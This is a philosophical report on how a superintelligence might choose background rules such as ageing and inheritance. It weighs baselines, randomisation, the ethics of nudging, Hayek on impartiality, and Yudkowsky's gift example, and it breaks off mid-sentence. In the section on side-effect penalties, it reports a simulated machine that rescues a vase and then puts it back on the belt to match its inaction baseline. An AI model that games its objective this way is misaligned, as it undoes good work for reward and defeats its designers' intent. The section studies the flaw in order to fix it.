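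Before we can describe the world without the superintelligence, we have to say what kept it away, and each answer gives a different world. If a small accident had stopped it, its developers would presumably have fixed the fault and switched it on the next day, so the baseline would be much like the actual world. If they had run out of money, a rival company with different ideas about ageing might have finished a similar machine six months later. If governments had banned the research, the world would have no superintelligence for decades, but it would have inspectors, treaties and perhaps a black market in computer chips.

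Worlds that start out almost identical also become more different over time. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that if any person's parents had conceived even a month later, they would have had a different child. The arrival of a superintelligence would alter the daily routine of most couples at least slightly, so within a few years nearly every newborn would be someone who doesn't exist in the baseline world. The superintelligence could not give these people the lives they would have had without it, because without it they would never have been born. A court can ignore this problem because it usually deals with a few years of lost earnings for one victim, who existed before the accident, while a baseline for background rules would have to last for centuries.

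The superintelligence could estimate how likely each version of the world without it was and give people what they could have expected on average, but that average may describe a life that nobody would have led. If half of the possible worlds had suffered a nuclear war and the other half had abolished poverty, the average would be moderate misery, which would not have happened in any of them.

Even if we could settle on one of these worlds, a superintelligence that wanted to keep people on that path would have to work out which discoveries they would have made without it, and make sure that these arrived on the right dates. If there would have been a famine in 2090 without it, the superintelligence would have to let the famine happen, or even cause it. Someone starving that year could fairly complain that the superintelligence had arranged her life in detail.

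### Inaction from now on

A superintelligence that does nothing doesn't have to reconstruct any history. It lets events continue from the present state of the world, including any effects its own arrival has had.

Ivanković and Moles give an example of a manager who knowingly keeps a layout he inherited. Carolyn, who knows behavioural science, loses her job after customers protest against how she arranged the food. The remaining staff know nothing about behavioural science but happen to arrange it in nearly the same order. James then takes over, knowing as much as Carolyn did. He sees what the layout will lead people to choose and happily leaves it alone. Anyone who had a complaint against Carolyn seems to have the same one against James. Grill similarly concludes that if changing a choice context would take no effort or sacrifice, leaving it unchanged needs a justification just as much as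 changing it does. Ivanković and Moles rely on James's foresight, and some philosophers would object that he only foresees the effects and doesn't intend them.

There is also a problem about what doing nothing means. AI researchers have had to define it exactly, because they want machines to avoid causing damage on the way to a goal. A robot whose task is to fetch a box might break a vase in its path if its instructions don't mention vases. One remedy is to penalise the machine for changing the world more than it has to, and this requires a baseline. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compared three in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018):

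- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the machine began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the machine had never done anything.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the machine had done nothing at its latest step, with the effects of its earlier steps left in place.

These can disagree completely. Suppose people live for 80 years on average and human medicine adds two years every decade. In the first decade, a superintelligence changes the rule for ageing, which adds another 40 years and raises the average to 122. It then considers three plans for the second decade: do nothing more, reverse its own change, or reverse its own change and also undo the progress of human medicine. The table treats each decade as one step and gives the average lifespan at the end of the second decade and its distance in years from each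 baseline.

| Plan for the second decade | Average lifespan | Distance from starting state (80) | Distance from inaction (84) | Distance from stepwise inaction (124) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing more | 124 | 44 | 40 | 0 |
| Reverse its own change | 84 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Reverse its own change and undo medical progress | 80 | 0 | 4 | 44 |

Each baseline favours a different plan. Krakovna and colleagues measured distance instead by which states of the world had become harder to reach, but their simulations showed similar conflicts. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who wants to eat it. A machine with the starting-state baseline made the same mistake as the superintelligence that undoes the work of human doctors. It took the sushi off the belt because eating it would have changed the world irreversibly.

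The inaction baseline doesn't have this problem, but it can reward a machine for undoing its own good work. In another simulation, a machine had to rescue a vase from a belt that would carry it to destruction. The machine rescued the vase, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have been there if the machine had done nothing.

The stepwise baseline removes both incentives, and later researchers often preferred it. Its weakness is that the machine's earlier effects become part of it. Krakovna's 2020 article on the trade-offs between baselines gives the example of a machine that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase lands, it would break whether or not the machine did anything at that step, so the simplest version of the baseline doesn't count the breakage. The usual fix is to predict the consequences of each step in advance and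 penalise the machine when it lets go of the vase.

That repair can leave a machine with no reason to clean up after itself. Suppose it has to open a door to do an errand, and the wind will blow through the doorway and knock over a vase. The machine incurs the penalty when it opens the door, and closing the door afterward counts as another departure from what would have happened. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both cancel the machine's own effects. We want only the first because we want vases to stay whole, and no comparison with inaction can supply that preference.

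The stepwise baseline also depends on the length of a step. If each step in the lifespan example lasted twenty years instead of ten, the superintelligence's change would fall within the latest step, and the baseline would be 84 instead of 124. It can also be unclear what "doing nothing" means. For a driver on a winding road, it could mean holding the wheel still or braking to a stop. For a superintelligence that had to work constantly to keep people from growing frail, it could mean continuing that work or stopping it.

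### Drawing the rules at random

If every deliberate choice of rules is a way of steering, the superintelligence could leave the choice to chance. The political theorist Martin Wilkinson holds that manipulation requires an agent who wants to control, by underhand means, what someone else believes or does. In a 2013 paper that Ivanković and Moles quote, he says that a random layout leaves nobody "under anyone else's control". People also accept draws as fair in other settings, such as a coin toss to decide which team kicks off, where the losing captain can't complain that the referee preferred the other side. If a superintelligence chose the law of inheritance by lot, it could likewise tell a disappointed younger daughter that nobody had favoured her brother.

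Someone still has to choose the options that chance picks from. Ivanković and Moles find it hard to imagine what a randomised park would be, or how a doctor could randomise the way she describes an operation. Grill thinks that avoiding deliberate nudges by randomising "seems silly". Even when the options are clear, someone has to decide how likely each one is. Suppose the superintelligence wants to pick a human lifespan at random between 80 and 800 years. If it makes every lifespan in that range equally likely, the chance of getting more than 440 years is one half. It could instead pick the speed of ageing at random, since someone who ages at half the speed lives twice as long. If it makes every speed between the same two limits equally likely, that chance falls to one in eleven. Chance can't decide between these methods, since both are random.

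Some options would also be disastrous. Ivanković and Moles give the example of a canteen where displaying iron-enriched food prominently would benefit most customers but could seriously harm those with haemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up in the body and damages organs. A completely random layout might put that food in front of them. If the manager removes the dangerous layouts before the draw, she is already choosing layouts by their effects, and Ivanković and Moles ask why she shouldn't also remove the ones that do nobody any good. The danger is much greater with background rules, because a superintelligence that picked laws of nature at random from all possible ones would almost certainly get a world in which nobody could live.

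Choosing rules at random also doesn't take away the superintelligence's power. Suppose it draws a rule under which people die of old age at thirty. If it draws again, it has a veto over every result. If it keeps the rule, it allows deaths that it could easily prevent, and must justify not preventing them.

A draw can still be a good way to decide between rules that are about equally good and differ mainly in whom they favour. Siblings might accept a draw between two inheritance laws more readily than anyone's decision. But someone would already have decided to include those two laws and exclude others, such as one that let the eldest son inherit his sisters as property.

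## Does foreseeing a rule's effects make setting it a choice of outcomes?

If no arrangement is neutral, a superintelligence influences people whether it changes their rules or keeps them the same. Critics of nudging can accept this because they object to influencing people on purpose, which still seems avoidable.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made this reply in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They compare two employers. One sets up a voluntary pension plan, which gives her employees a new option. The other knows where her employees' decision-making tends to go wrong and designs a plan around those weaknesses so that they will save more. Neither forces anyone to save. But Hausman and Welch think the second employer reduces her employees' autonomy, meaning their control over their own evaluations and deliberation,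 because what they do now partly reflects her tactics.

Hausman and Welch think seat belt laws are sometimes justified even though they are paternalistic, and they point out that a driver who reluctantly obeys has still decided to obey. They worry more about an imaginary government that uses subliminal messages on television to get people to brush their teeth. In a passage that Gingerich (2015) quotes, they say that attempts to undermine people's control over their deliberation are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as open coercion.

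They also accept part of the inevitability argument, agreeing that if someone can't avoid shaping a choice, shaping it must be permissible. Yet they insist that calculated shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another", even where accidental surroundings would have distorted the choice just as much. They compare this with persuasion. People may accept an argument because of the speaker's smile or air of authority, and perhaps purely rational persuasion never happens. Even then, someone who offers facts would have a very different aim from someone who exploits inattention.

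The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff (2012), in *Old wine in new casks*, criticises libertarian paternalism on similar grounds. According to Ivanković and Moles, he holds that a government can avoid a morally suspect relationship with its citizens by not nudging them. Grill quotes him calling nudges manipulative partly because governments use them "with the intention of affecting people's choices".

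In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) replies that nudges leave freedom of choice intact and that people always exercise their agency within some choice architecture. Hausman and Welch could agree with both statements, since they accept that the employees remain free to choose and that something would have influenced them anyway.

Viki Pedersen argues in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* that because choice architects will contribute to what other people do in any case, they may consider what they are contributing to. For example, a shopkeeper who would rather not help people smoke can keep the cigarettes under the counter. She is deciding about her own part in her customers' smoking, not replacing their judgment with hers. Pedersen would say that her own part is often within her legitimate sphere of control. This argument works well for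 a shopkeeper whose customers can shop elsewhere, but it is less convincing for a superintelligence that sets the rules for everyone. The superintelligence's sphere of control would include every human life, and whether that could be legitimate is the question in dispute.

### Carolyn, Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles answer the critics by considering what the person in charge knows. In their version of the canteen story, a customer recognises Carolyn's layout from a magazine article and complains that she is manipulating him. Carolyn replies that she has to pick some layout, and that she has a fairly good idea of how any of the available ones would steer her customers.

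Naïve Bill also runs a canteen. After one week at "Heuristics School", he understands the effects of only one layout. If he uses it, the customer has a fair complaint, because Bill could have picked another layout without knowing what it would do. Neither Carolyn nor James, the manager who knowingly kept the layout he inherited, has that option.

Ivanković and Moles distinguish control over a canteen from control over its effects on customers. Anyone in charge can move the food around, but controlling the effects also requires being able to predict them. Bill controls the effects only when he uses his one insight, while Carolyn controls them whatever she does. Ivanković and Moles conclude that people can blame Carolyn for how she uses this control, but not for having it. A customer who wants cake can still argue that his health is none of her business.

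The customer's complaint was that Bill could have chosen a layout blindly. Each lesson in how to influence people leaves him fewer layouts whose effects he can't predict, so by that standard he becomes less blameworthy as he learns more. This seems odd, and it is harder to accept if Bill enrolled at the school knowing where it would lead. People who build a superintelligence are in a similar position. Once the machine can predict the effects of every rule, it can't avoid controlling those effects, but its developers could have chosen not to build it.

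The necessary knowledge may be modest. Ivanković and Moles imagine a prison warden who has only green and red paint, and good evidence that green calms prisoners while red makes them more aggressive. He is no expert on behaviour, but he knows what both options do. They also describe Bridget, who can predict the effects of several layouts but not all of them. They think she can still avoid controlling the effects by choosing a layout whose effects she can't predict. A superintelligence might be in her position for a long time, understanding some possible rules well and others very little.

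Carolyn knows that meat eaters may resist if she puts a vegan dish in the most prominent place, so she puts it in the second most prominent. But even she doesn't know what any particular customer will eat. Ivanković and Moles compare her to the designer of a casino, who can arrange things so that most gamblers leave with less money than they brought, but can't tell whether a given person will stay at the roulette table.

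Knowing a rule's general effects is enough for many complaints, even without knowing how it will affect each person. If a superintelligence slowed ageing but left the age of menopause unchanged, it would know that the rule put women at a disadvantage, even if it had never studied any individual woman. If it knew that a rule would kill one person in a thousand, it would be choosing to accept those deaths, even though it didn't choose who would die.

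### Intending an effect and foreseeing it

Carolyn can't avoid knowing what effects her layout will have, but she might still choose it for other reasons. Grill describes someone who designs a park purely on grounds of cost and beauty. The designer may foresee that a Zen garden would lead people to meditate and that a large lawn would lead them to play football, but she gives neither effect any weight in choosing a design. Grill expects critics of nudging not to object to this. So foresight gives the designer control over the effects without forcing her to aim at them.

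Many philosophers think that the difference between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it matters. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory may foresee that the explosion will kill people living nearby. Another pilot kills the same number of people to terrify the survivors. According to the doctrine of double effect, the first may be justified in circumstances where the second is not, because he doesn't use anyone's death as a means to his end.

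Ivanković and Moles suspect that the difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it matters less when someone can predict the effect with reasonable certainty. They appeal to experiments by Joshua Knobe, who in 2003 asked people about a company chairman deciding whether to start a new programme. The chairman hears that it will raise profits and harm the environment, and says he doesn't care about the environment. In response, 82 percent said he harmed the environment intentionally. In a version where the programme would help the environment, only 23 percent said he helped it intentionally. The experiments suggest that people who lost out under a superintelligence's rules would tend to think it had hurt them on purpose, even if the harm was only a side effect. But the experiments measured how people describe such cases, not whether causing the harm is permissible, which is what the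 doctrine of double effect is about.

Grill goes further and argues that there is nothing wrong with intending to influence people. Someone who puts up a warning sign by a power station intends to keep people away from it, and someone who paints rubbish bins yellow may intend to reduce littering. Hausman and Welch could accept the sign, since it gives people a reason to keep away. The bins are a harder case for them, because the colour isn't a reason not to litter, though it does make a bin easier to find. Grill judges such influence by whether its aim is a legitimate concern of the person who has it.

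Intentions also matter in practice because they affect what the rule-setter does next. Suppose a superintelligence ends ageing to spare people from frailty, and foresees that landowners will keep their estates for centuries. If the landowners unexpectedly gave their land away, the superintelligence would have no reason to respond, because it never wanted them to keep the land. A superintelligence that had ended ageing to preserve large estates would have a reason to change the rules again. People who want to plan their lives around stable rules should therefore prefer a rule-setter that doesn't aim at particular results. But the landowners' children lose the same inheritance whether the superintelligence intended that or only foresaw it.

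### Hayek on ignorance and impartiality

The economist Friedrich Hayek connected foresight with taking sides in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), his argument against central economic planning. He contrasts formal rules, such as the Highway Code, with orders that tell people where to go. Lawgivers who make formal rules don't know which particular people the rules will help or what ends they will serve, and Hayek calls this ignorance "the most important criterion of formal rules".

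Hayek admits that it sounds strange to praise a system of government because it knows less about its own effects. His defence is partly economic, since people can plan only if fixed rules make the state's actions predictable. It is also moral, since a state that can foresee exactly what each possible measure would do to particular people chooses who gains. Being impartial, he says, means having no answer to the kind of question that we would settle by tossing a coin. In a world of perfect foresight, "the state could hardly do anything and remain impartial", and a law would become a tool that the lawgiver uses on people rather than one they can use as they like.

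Ivanković and Moles excuse Carolyn because her foresight leaves her no way to avoid control over the effects of her layout. Hayek denies that a lawgiver with such foresight could be impartial. These positions are compatible, because someone who can't avoid taking a side can still have taken one. Carolyn partly meets Hayek's criterion, since she doesn't know which of her customers will eat better. But she knows whether the layout will favor fruit or cake, so she isn't impartial between them.

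Real lawgivers often know more than Hayek's criterion allows. A city that bans wooden houses to prevent fires knows that the local sawmill owner will lose money. Hayek concedes that the short-run effects of building regulations and factory laws on particular people "may be clearly known". He thinks such laws are acceptable if they are meant to be permanent and nobody uses them to favour or harm particular people. The short-run effects should not be "the guiding consideration". He says the line between formal rules and planning blurs as these effects become more important compared with the unpredictable long-run effects.

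This concession changes the test from one of what lawgivers know to one of what guides them, which brings back the distinction between intending and foreseeing. A human legislature can pass the new test fairly easily, because it can be guided by the long run rather than by the near-term effects it foresees. It can say that it banned wooden houses for the sake of people in the next century, whoever they turn out to be. If a superintelligence could foresee the long-run effects as well, its impartiality would depend entirely on its motives.

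A superintelligence also couldn't disregard effects altogether, because it would then have no grounds for preferring one rule to another. Hayek doesn't ask lawgivers to do that. He says that formal rules should have the form most likely to benefit, on the whole, all the people they affect, and a lawgiver can't judge this without some expectation of what the rules will do. The lawgiver has to consider benefits in general without knowing who will receive them.

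### A race or a lot

A small model makes it easier to see what foresight adds. Call the rule *r* and the relevant facts about people *t*. These facts might include their abilities, their wants and where they live. How people behave depends on both, so we can write their behaviour as *b*(*r*, *t*). The outcome depends on the rule and on what people do under it, so we can write it as *f*(*r*, *b*). Together these give

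outcome = *f*(*r*, *b*(*r*, *t*)).

At the design stage, the facts about people are already fixed and only the rule can vary. A rule-setter who knows *t*, *b* and *f* can work out the outcome of each available rule, so when it picks a rule, it also picks the outcome. A rule-setter who doesn't know *t* can list the same rules but can't work out their outcomes.

Suppose Ann and Ben want the same plot of land. One rule would have them race for it, and the other would have them draw lots. Ann is the faster runner, but Ben would happen to win if they drew lots. The table shows how three rule-setters would estimate Ann's chance of getting the land.

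| What the rule-setter knows | Ann's chance in a race | Ann's chance in a draw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Ann and Ben | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| That Ann is faster | 1 | 1/2 |
| That Ann is faster and Ben would win the draw | 1 | 0 |

The ignorant rule-setter still affects who gets the land. If it chooses the race, Ann gets the plot, and if it chooses the draw, Ben does. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence, meaning that a different choice would have led to a different outcome. But the rule-setter can't use this dependence to help either of them. Yudkowsky points out that a bird chirping at the window of a superintelligence's programmers could also have a huge effect on humanity's future, though the bird has no control over that effect.

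If a rule-setter knows that Ann runs faster than Ben, choosing a race for the land amounts to giving it to her. The rule-setter can still avoid choosing between them by using a draw, although Ann might complain that this halves her chance. If it can also predict that Ben will win the draw, it has no way to avoid choosing. Ann and Ben may both feel that the draw is fair because neither knows the result, but the rule-setter knows that it is giving the land to Ben.

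Foresight gives a rule-setter control only over outcomes that differ between the rules available to it. If Ann were going to win the draw as well, she would get the land under either rule, and even a rule-setter that knew everything could not change that by choosing between them. To help Ben, it would need a third rule, or perhaps just a draw held a minute later with a different result.

Control also comes in degrees. A rule-setter that was 70 percent sure Ann was faster could choose the race and so raise her chance, by its own estimate, to 0.7. Ivanković and Moles treat inevitability as a threshold, which Carolyn has reached and Bridget hasn't. That may suit the question of whether someone could have avoided control altogether, but it exaggerates the difference between Bridget and Carolyn.

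A rule-setter that doesn't know which individuals its rule will affect can still predict what kinds of people it will favor. Suppose the same rule will apply to 1,000 plots of land, each wanted by two people. If each pair races, the faster runners get all 1,000 plots. If each pair draws lots, they get about 500. A rule-setter that has never heard of Ann or Ben can work this out, so its ignorance lets it be impartial between the two of them but not between faster and slower runners. Carolyn has much the same kind of knowledge about her customers.

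### How much could a superintelligence predict?

The third rule-setter may be impossible for anything larger than a plot of land. Yudkowsky says no amount of computing power would let anyone simulate people perfectly, because people are subject to random quantum events. He also worries that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. A machine that avoided creating such people might have to predict individuals less accurately.

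He uses the word "spread" for unpredictability in what someone would want. A person might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Her wish might depend on quantum chance, on facts nobody knows, or on calculations that would take too long. Only the spread from quantum chance would remain for every possible predictor. A superintelligence could reduce the other kinds by collecting more information or computing faster, so human experience is a poor guide to how much spread would remain.

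Yudkowsky expects populations to be much easier to predict than individuals. A machine might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of humanity would agree with some proposition, without being sure about any particular person. He calls it impossible to predict that a certain person will walk into a barbershop in Spokane five years from now, though he adds that he may have overlooked a shortcut. A superintelligence that could predict populations but not individuals would resemble Carolyn more than the rule-setter that can predict the draw.

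Yudkowsky proposes leaving options open where humanity's course is unpredictable. That is sensible restraint, but a machine implementing CEV still has to foresee at least the broad effects of a rule to choose on humanity's behalf. If it had no idea how people would fare if ageing became optional, it could hardly tell whether they would want that after thinking about it for longer. The effects it has to foresee include which kinds of people would gain.

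A superintelligence could also predict what will happen to individuals much better for the near future than for the distant future. On the day it changed the rule for ageing, it would probably know of a 94-year-old with a failing heart who would live if the rule took effect that day and die if it took effect a month later. It couldn't know who would be alive in two hundred years, because small accidents affect who is born. It could therefore come closest to Hayek's ideal by setting rules that start late. If a new inheritance law applied only to people born more than a century from now, the superintelligence would know none of them, but it would still know whether the law favoured eldest children. Starting late would also have a drawback, since a rule against frailty that started in a century would come too late for nearly everyone now alive.

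### Choosing not to know

A superintelligence might instead refuse to find out what its rules would do. Ivanković and Moles consider a similar proposal for canteens, keeping behavioural experts out of the job. They admit that control over the effects would then no longer be inevitable. But they think excluding the experts would be very hard as knowledge of behaviour spreads, and might deprive people of useful help or leave them to companies that exploit their weaknesses for profit.

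An employer could also let experts design things but forbid them to consider how the design will affect behaviour. Grill points out that this would be hard to monitor. A park designer who thinks local people are lonely might place the benches close together and facing each other, and say they look better that way. Grill adds that just knowing that research on behaviour exists makes a difference, because a designer then has to decide whether to use it or avoid it.

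Ivanković and Moles mention that Carolyn needn't be an expert, so long as she employs experts and can tell them what to do. A superintelligence that could work out a rule's effects in a second, but hadn't yet, would be much like a manager with an expert in the next room. We don't usually excuse that kind of ignorance. A chemist who sold an untested medicine couldn't defend herself by saying she didn't know which patients it would poison.

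Partial ignorance looks more promising. Examiners often read and mark papers without knowing who wrote them. A superintelligence could predict that a rule would make three million people lose their homes, and compare this with the results of other rules, without finding out who those people were. It would then know enough to avoid disasters but not enough to favour Ann over Ben. This would be close to the position of Hayek's lawgiver, who thinks about benefits in general.

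Removing names from a superintelligence's predictions would not make its choice of rules neutral, because it could still see which kinds of people gain, just as an examiner marking anonymous papers still rewards good writing. Some people are also easy to recognise from a description. If one woman owned a tenth of the land in a country, any useful prediction about a new inheritance law would reveal what happened to her. People might also have no way to check whether a superintelligence had looked at the names, whereas a school can let candidates watch someone cover the names on their papers.

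### How finely can a choice of rules steer?

A rule-setter with perfect foresight can still choose only from the rules available to it. Information theory measures the size of that choice in bits. Choosing one of *N* options takes log₂ *N* bits, so a choice between two options takes one bit, and each doubling of the number of options adds another.

Yudkowsky uses this measure to limit how much the programmers of a superintelligence influence the future. If their first definition of what humanity wants doesn't work, he would allow them at least three tries, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence (log₂ 3 is about 1.58). Sixteen tries would give them four bits, and he thinks they should be extremely reluctant to go that far. He calls it gerrymandering when someone looks through several acceptable solutions for the one that suits her best. He is willing to let the machine itself search a small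 number of definitions, provided that it settles for one that is good enough.

We can count a rule-setter's options in the same way, though this comparison is original to this report. Suppose a superintelligence can choose among 1,024 rulesets, which gives it ten bits. Suppose also that we care about one yes-or-no fact for each of eight billion people, such as whether they will own a home at age fifty. Settling each fact separately would take eight billion bits. The number of possible combinations has about 2.4 billion digits, and the superintelligence can bring about at most 1,024 of them.

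Even with perfect foresight, then, the superintelligence could not decide person by person who owned a home. To give ten people any possible combination of owning and not owning, it would need at least 1,024 rulesets, one for each combination. An eleventh person would double that number. Case-by-case intervention has no such limit because it can settle each person's outcome separately. This difference between setting rules and managing lives doesn't depend on what the rule-setter knows or intends.

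But bits measure how finely someone can steer, and a choice of very few bits can still have large effects. Choosing between a world where everyone ages and one where nobody does takes a single bit, yet it affects eight billion lives, because the rule changes everyone's life in the same direction. If each ruleset instead determined who owned a home as though by a separate coin toss for each person, about four billion people would own homes under every ruleset. The best of the 1,024 rulesets would produce only about 145,000 more homeowners than the average.

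The figure of 1,024 is also arbitrary. It is the number of possible rulesets with ten yes-or-no clauses, and a real rule-setter would have more to decide. If it could set the human lifespan to any whole number of days between 80 and 800 years, that choice alone would take about 18 bits to specify.

Yudkowsky's demand that people be able to learn the rules limits how much a superintelligence could decide by choosing them. One proposed test is that a person should be able to read the whole law in a month. At 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day, that is 7.2 million words, or about 43 million characters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English text carries roughly one bit per letter. On that estimate, the longest law that passed the test would hold about 43 million bits, enough to settle one yes-or-no fact for one in every 185 people on Earth.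 A small set of rules would hold far less.

That limit applies only if the rules people learn are complete. A superintelligence might announce a short, clear rule about ageing and say only that it will take effect some time next year. If it could choose the exact second, it would have more than 31 million options, or about 25 bits. Few people would care which second it chose, but the choice could affect who met whom that day and which children were later born. A superintelligence that could foresee such effects would have more than twice as many bits to steer with as it had when choosing among 1,024 rulesets.

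## Are people's choices their own if the rules were picked to fit them?

A rule-setter that foresees how people will respond to each rule can pick the one that gets the response it wants. The people under that rule still decide for themselves how hard to work and what to save, and they live with the results. It is less clear whether they are steering their own lives. Yudkowsky explores this in *Free to Optimize* using the example of a small gift of money.

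### A gift of $250

Suppose a very powerful AI wants you to make at least $1,000,000. It studies your mind and your circumstances and predicts that you would make $999,750 if it left you alone. So it gives you $250 and leaves, and you earn the rest. Yudkowsky asks how much of this you did by your own strength, and answers with a dialogue between two views. The dialogue is easier to follow if we imagine the speakers as a bookkeeper and a sceptic.

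The bookkeeper thinks the AI hardly interfered, because you made 99.975 percent of the money and the AI added only 0.025 percent. The sceptic replies that if you had done nothing, the AI would have predicted that too and given you the whole $1,000,000. You were going to end up with a million dollars however you lived, so she thinks your attempt to steer your future was an illusion.

The bookkeeper replies that your future did depend on you. The AI gave you $250 and left, and if you had then stopped working, you would have had $250. The sceptic answers that someone who was going to stop working would never have received $250. She compares this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a very accurate predictor. The predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave a second one, which holds a thousand dollars. It fills the boxes before you choose,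 so taking both always gets you a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed box. Yet the people who take one box are the ones who leave with a million. The sceptic takes one box, and she likewise thinks of the gift as depending on what she decides.

The bookkeeper and the sceptic agree about what happened, but when they imagine you working less, he holds the gift fixed and she lets it change. She objects to an AI that looks over the possible futures before she does and picks one. Determinism as such doesn't worry her, because if the laws of physics settle her future through her decisions, she says, she is still the one settling it.

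The bookkeeper tries to make this look absurd by imagining an AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do, so that you end up with $1,999,750. The bookkeeper argues that this AI must interfere more than one that gives you $250. The sceptic replies that it interferes less, because every dollar you earned was "a real added dollar". The bookkeeper then imagines an AI that gives you the same million because it wants you to have exactly $1,999,750, and the sceptic objects to that one. The table shows all three policies, assuming that the AI correctly predicts what you will earn.

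| Policy | Gift if you earn $999,750 | Final sum if you earn $999,750 | Gift if you earn nothing | Final sum if you earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top you up to $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Give you a flat $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Bring you to exactly $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |

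Because you earn $999,750, the flat grant and the exact target lead to the same gift and the same final sum, so nobody who saw only what happened could tell them apart. But if you had earned nothing, you would have ended up $999,750 poorer under the flat grant and no poorer under the exact target.

If you earn *e* and the AI gives you *g*(*e*), you end up with *e* + *g*(*e*). The top-up is *g*(*e*) = 1,000,000 − *e*, so your earnings cancel out, which doesn't happen with a flat grant. A policy in between might make up half of any shortfall. You would then end up with 500,000 + *e*/2, so each dollar you earned would add 50 cents to the total.

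The flat grant, which the sceptic prefers, is expensive. If the AI only wants to make sure that you have a million dollars, topping you up costs it $250, while the flat grant costs 4,000 times as much. An AI with limited resources and many people to help would have a strong reason to choose topping up, under which people's efforts make no difference to how much they end up with.

### Does it matter how the helper reasoned?

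The bookkeeper finds the sceptic's answer "a bit scary". The sceptic minds one gift of a million dollars and welcomes another, although the person, the money and the result are the same. She would also accept the $250 if the AI had only $250 to give, or if it had predicted her earnings in less detail. The value of help therefore seems to depend on exactly how the helper reached its decision, and the bookkeeper wonders how a benevolent AI could help somebody like her. He adds that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem are supposed to care only about what works.

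The sceptic replies that this depends on the subject. If she were trying to cure cancer, she wouldn't care who cured it or how. But in her own life, she wants to reach her goals partly by her own efforts. If she prefers that an outside agent not shape her future too tightly, a benevolent AI has to respect this, even if it means paying attention to its own reasoning.

One reader of the essay suggested a less peculiar account, in which you care about what the AI would have done if you had worked harder or less hard, and its algorithm matters only because it determines that. Another reader added that the difference in outcomes should be proportional to the difference in what you do. This account covers the bookkeeper's examples. An AI with only $250 couldn't have given a million to someone who did nothing, and an AI that couldn't predict earnings would have had to give everyone the same amount.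 On this account, if two AIs would make the same gifts in every possible case, it doesn't matter how either of them thinks.

Put that way, the preference is ordinary. People care whether a friend would stay if they lost their money, even if they never lose it. But someone who receives a million dollars from an AI can't easily find out what it would have given her in other circumstances. A public rule that pays everyone the same grant would help, because she could see that her neighbour, who earned nothing, received a million too.

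### A rule that fits one person or many

Even a public rule can depend on a prediction. Suppose you are the only person in the world, and the AI makes a law instead of a gift. The law gives everyone a single grant of a fixed size, which nothing will ever change. The AI predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it sets the grant at $250. The law is simple, and every dollar you earn under it makes you a dollar richer. But if you had been someone who would earn nothing, the AI would have set the grant at $1,000,000, so it has used the law to top you up to a million.

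There are two ways in which an outcome can depend on a person here. Dependence within a rule is what we find when we hold the rule fixed and ask what would happen if she acted differently. Dependence through the choice of rule is what we find when we ask which rule would have held if she had been disposed to act differently. In the notation used earlier, a rule-setter that knows the facts about people, *t*, makes the rule itself depend on them. If we write its choice as *R*(*t*), then

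outcome = *f*(*R*(*t*), *b*(*R*(*t*), *t*)).

If the rules were picked to fit people, facts about you affect the outcome both through what you do and through which rule you live under, and the second effect can cancel the first. Yudkowsky's comparison with gravity guarantees only that the outcome depends on what you do under a given rule. Gravity doesn't change to suit a badly built wing, but as far as anyone knows, its strength also wasn't chosen by someone who had studied the engineers, as rules picked to fit people would be.

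The number of people the rule covers matters a great deal. Suppose there are three, who will earn $999,750, $600,000 and nothing. To bring each of them to $1,000,000, the AI would need to give them $250, $400,000 and $1,000,000 respectively, which it can't do with a flat grant. A flat grant of $466,750 would bring their average to $1,000,000, but they would have $1,466,500, $1,066,750 and $466,750. Whatever size of grant the AI chose, the gaps between them would equal the gaps in their earnings.

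Each person also has less effect on the rule as the population grows. Suppose the AI gives each of *N* people the same grant, chosen so that they will have $1,000,000 on average, and suppose for simplicity that the grant doesn't affect how much they work. If you were going to earn a dollar less, the grant would be 1/*N* of a dollar larger, so you would end up 1 − 1/*N* dollars poorer. You would lose nothing if you were the only person, about 67 cents if there were three people, and almost the whole dollar if there were eight billion. The sceptic's complaint therefore barely applies to an individual in a large population.

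The problem remains for the population as a whole. If everyone had been inclined to work less, live more simply and earn $100,000 less, the grant would have been $100,000 larger, and the average would still have been $1 million. Each person could steer their own life, but together they couldn't change the average. That is a serious loss on Yudkowsky's own terms, since he wanted rules that would let people shape their futures together.

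A rule can also refer to what people earn. The AI could announce that it will top everybody up to a million dollars, and this single general rule would bring everyone to the same target. But it would do so openly, and people would soon notice that working no longer made them richer. A rule that gave each person a different target would need enough clauses to tell people apart, and the count in bits showed that a short set of rules has room for very few clauses.

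### Diana, Ernie and Professor Plum

In these examples the AI took people's characters as given and fitted a rule to them. A rule that lasts for generations also affects what people are like. Children who grew up under a common inheritance fund might care less about property than children whose parents were saving to leave them an estate. A superintelligence could foresee this when it chose the fund, and it would then be choosing some of people's dispositions as well as the conditions in which they act on them.

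Philosophers of free will have argued for years about an extreme case of this kind, invented by Alfred Mele. Kearns (2011) quotes it in full in *Aborting the zygote argument*. Diana, a goddess, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, so its past and its laws allow only one future. From the laws and the present state of everything, she works out that if she assembles a particular zygote in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man, Ernie, whose action will bring the event about. Ernie is sane and self-controlled, and nobody forces him to do anything. When the day comes, he thinks carefully, judges that the action is the best thing to do, and does it.

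Mele's zygote argument goes as follows:

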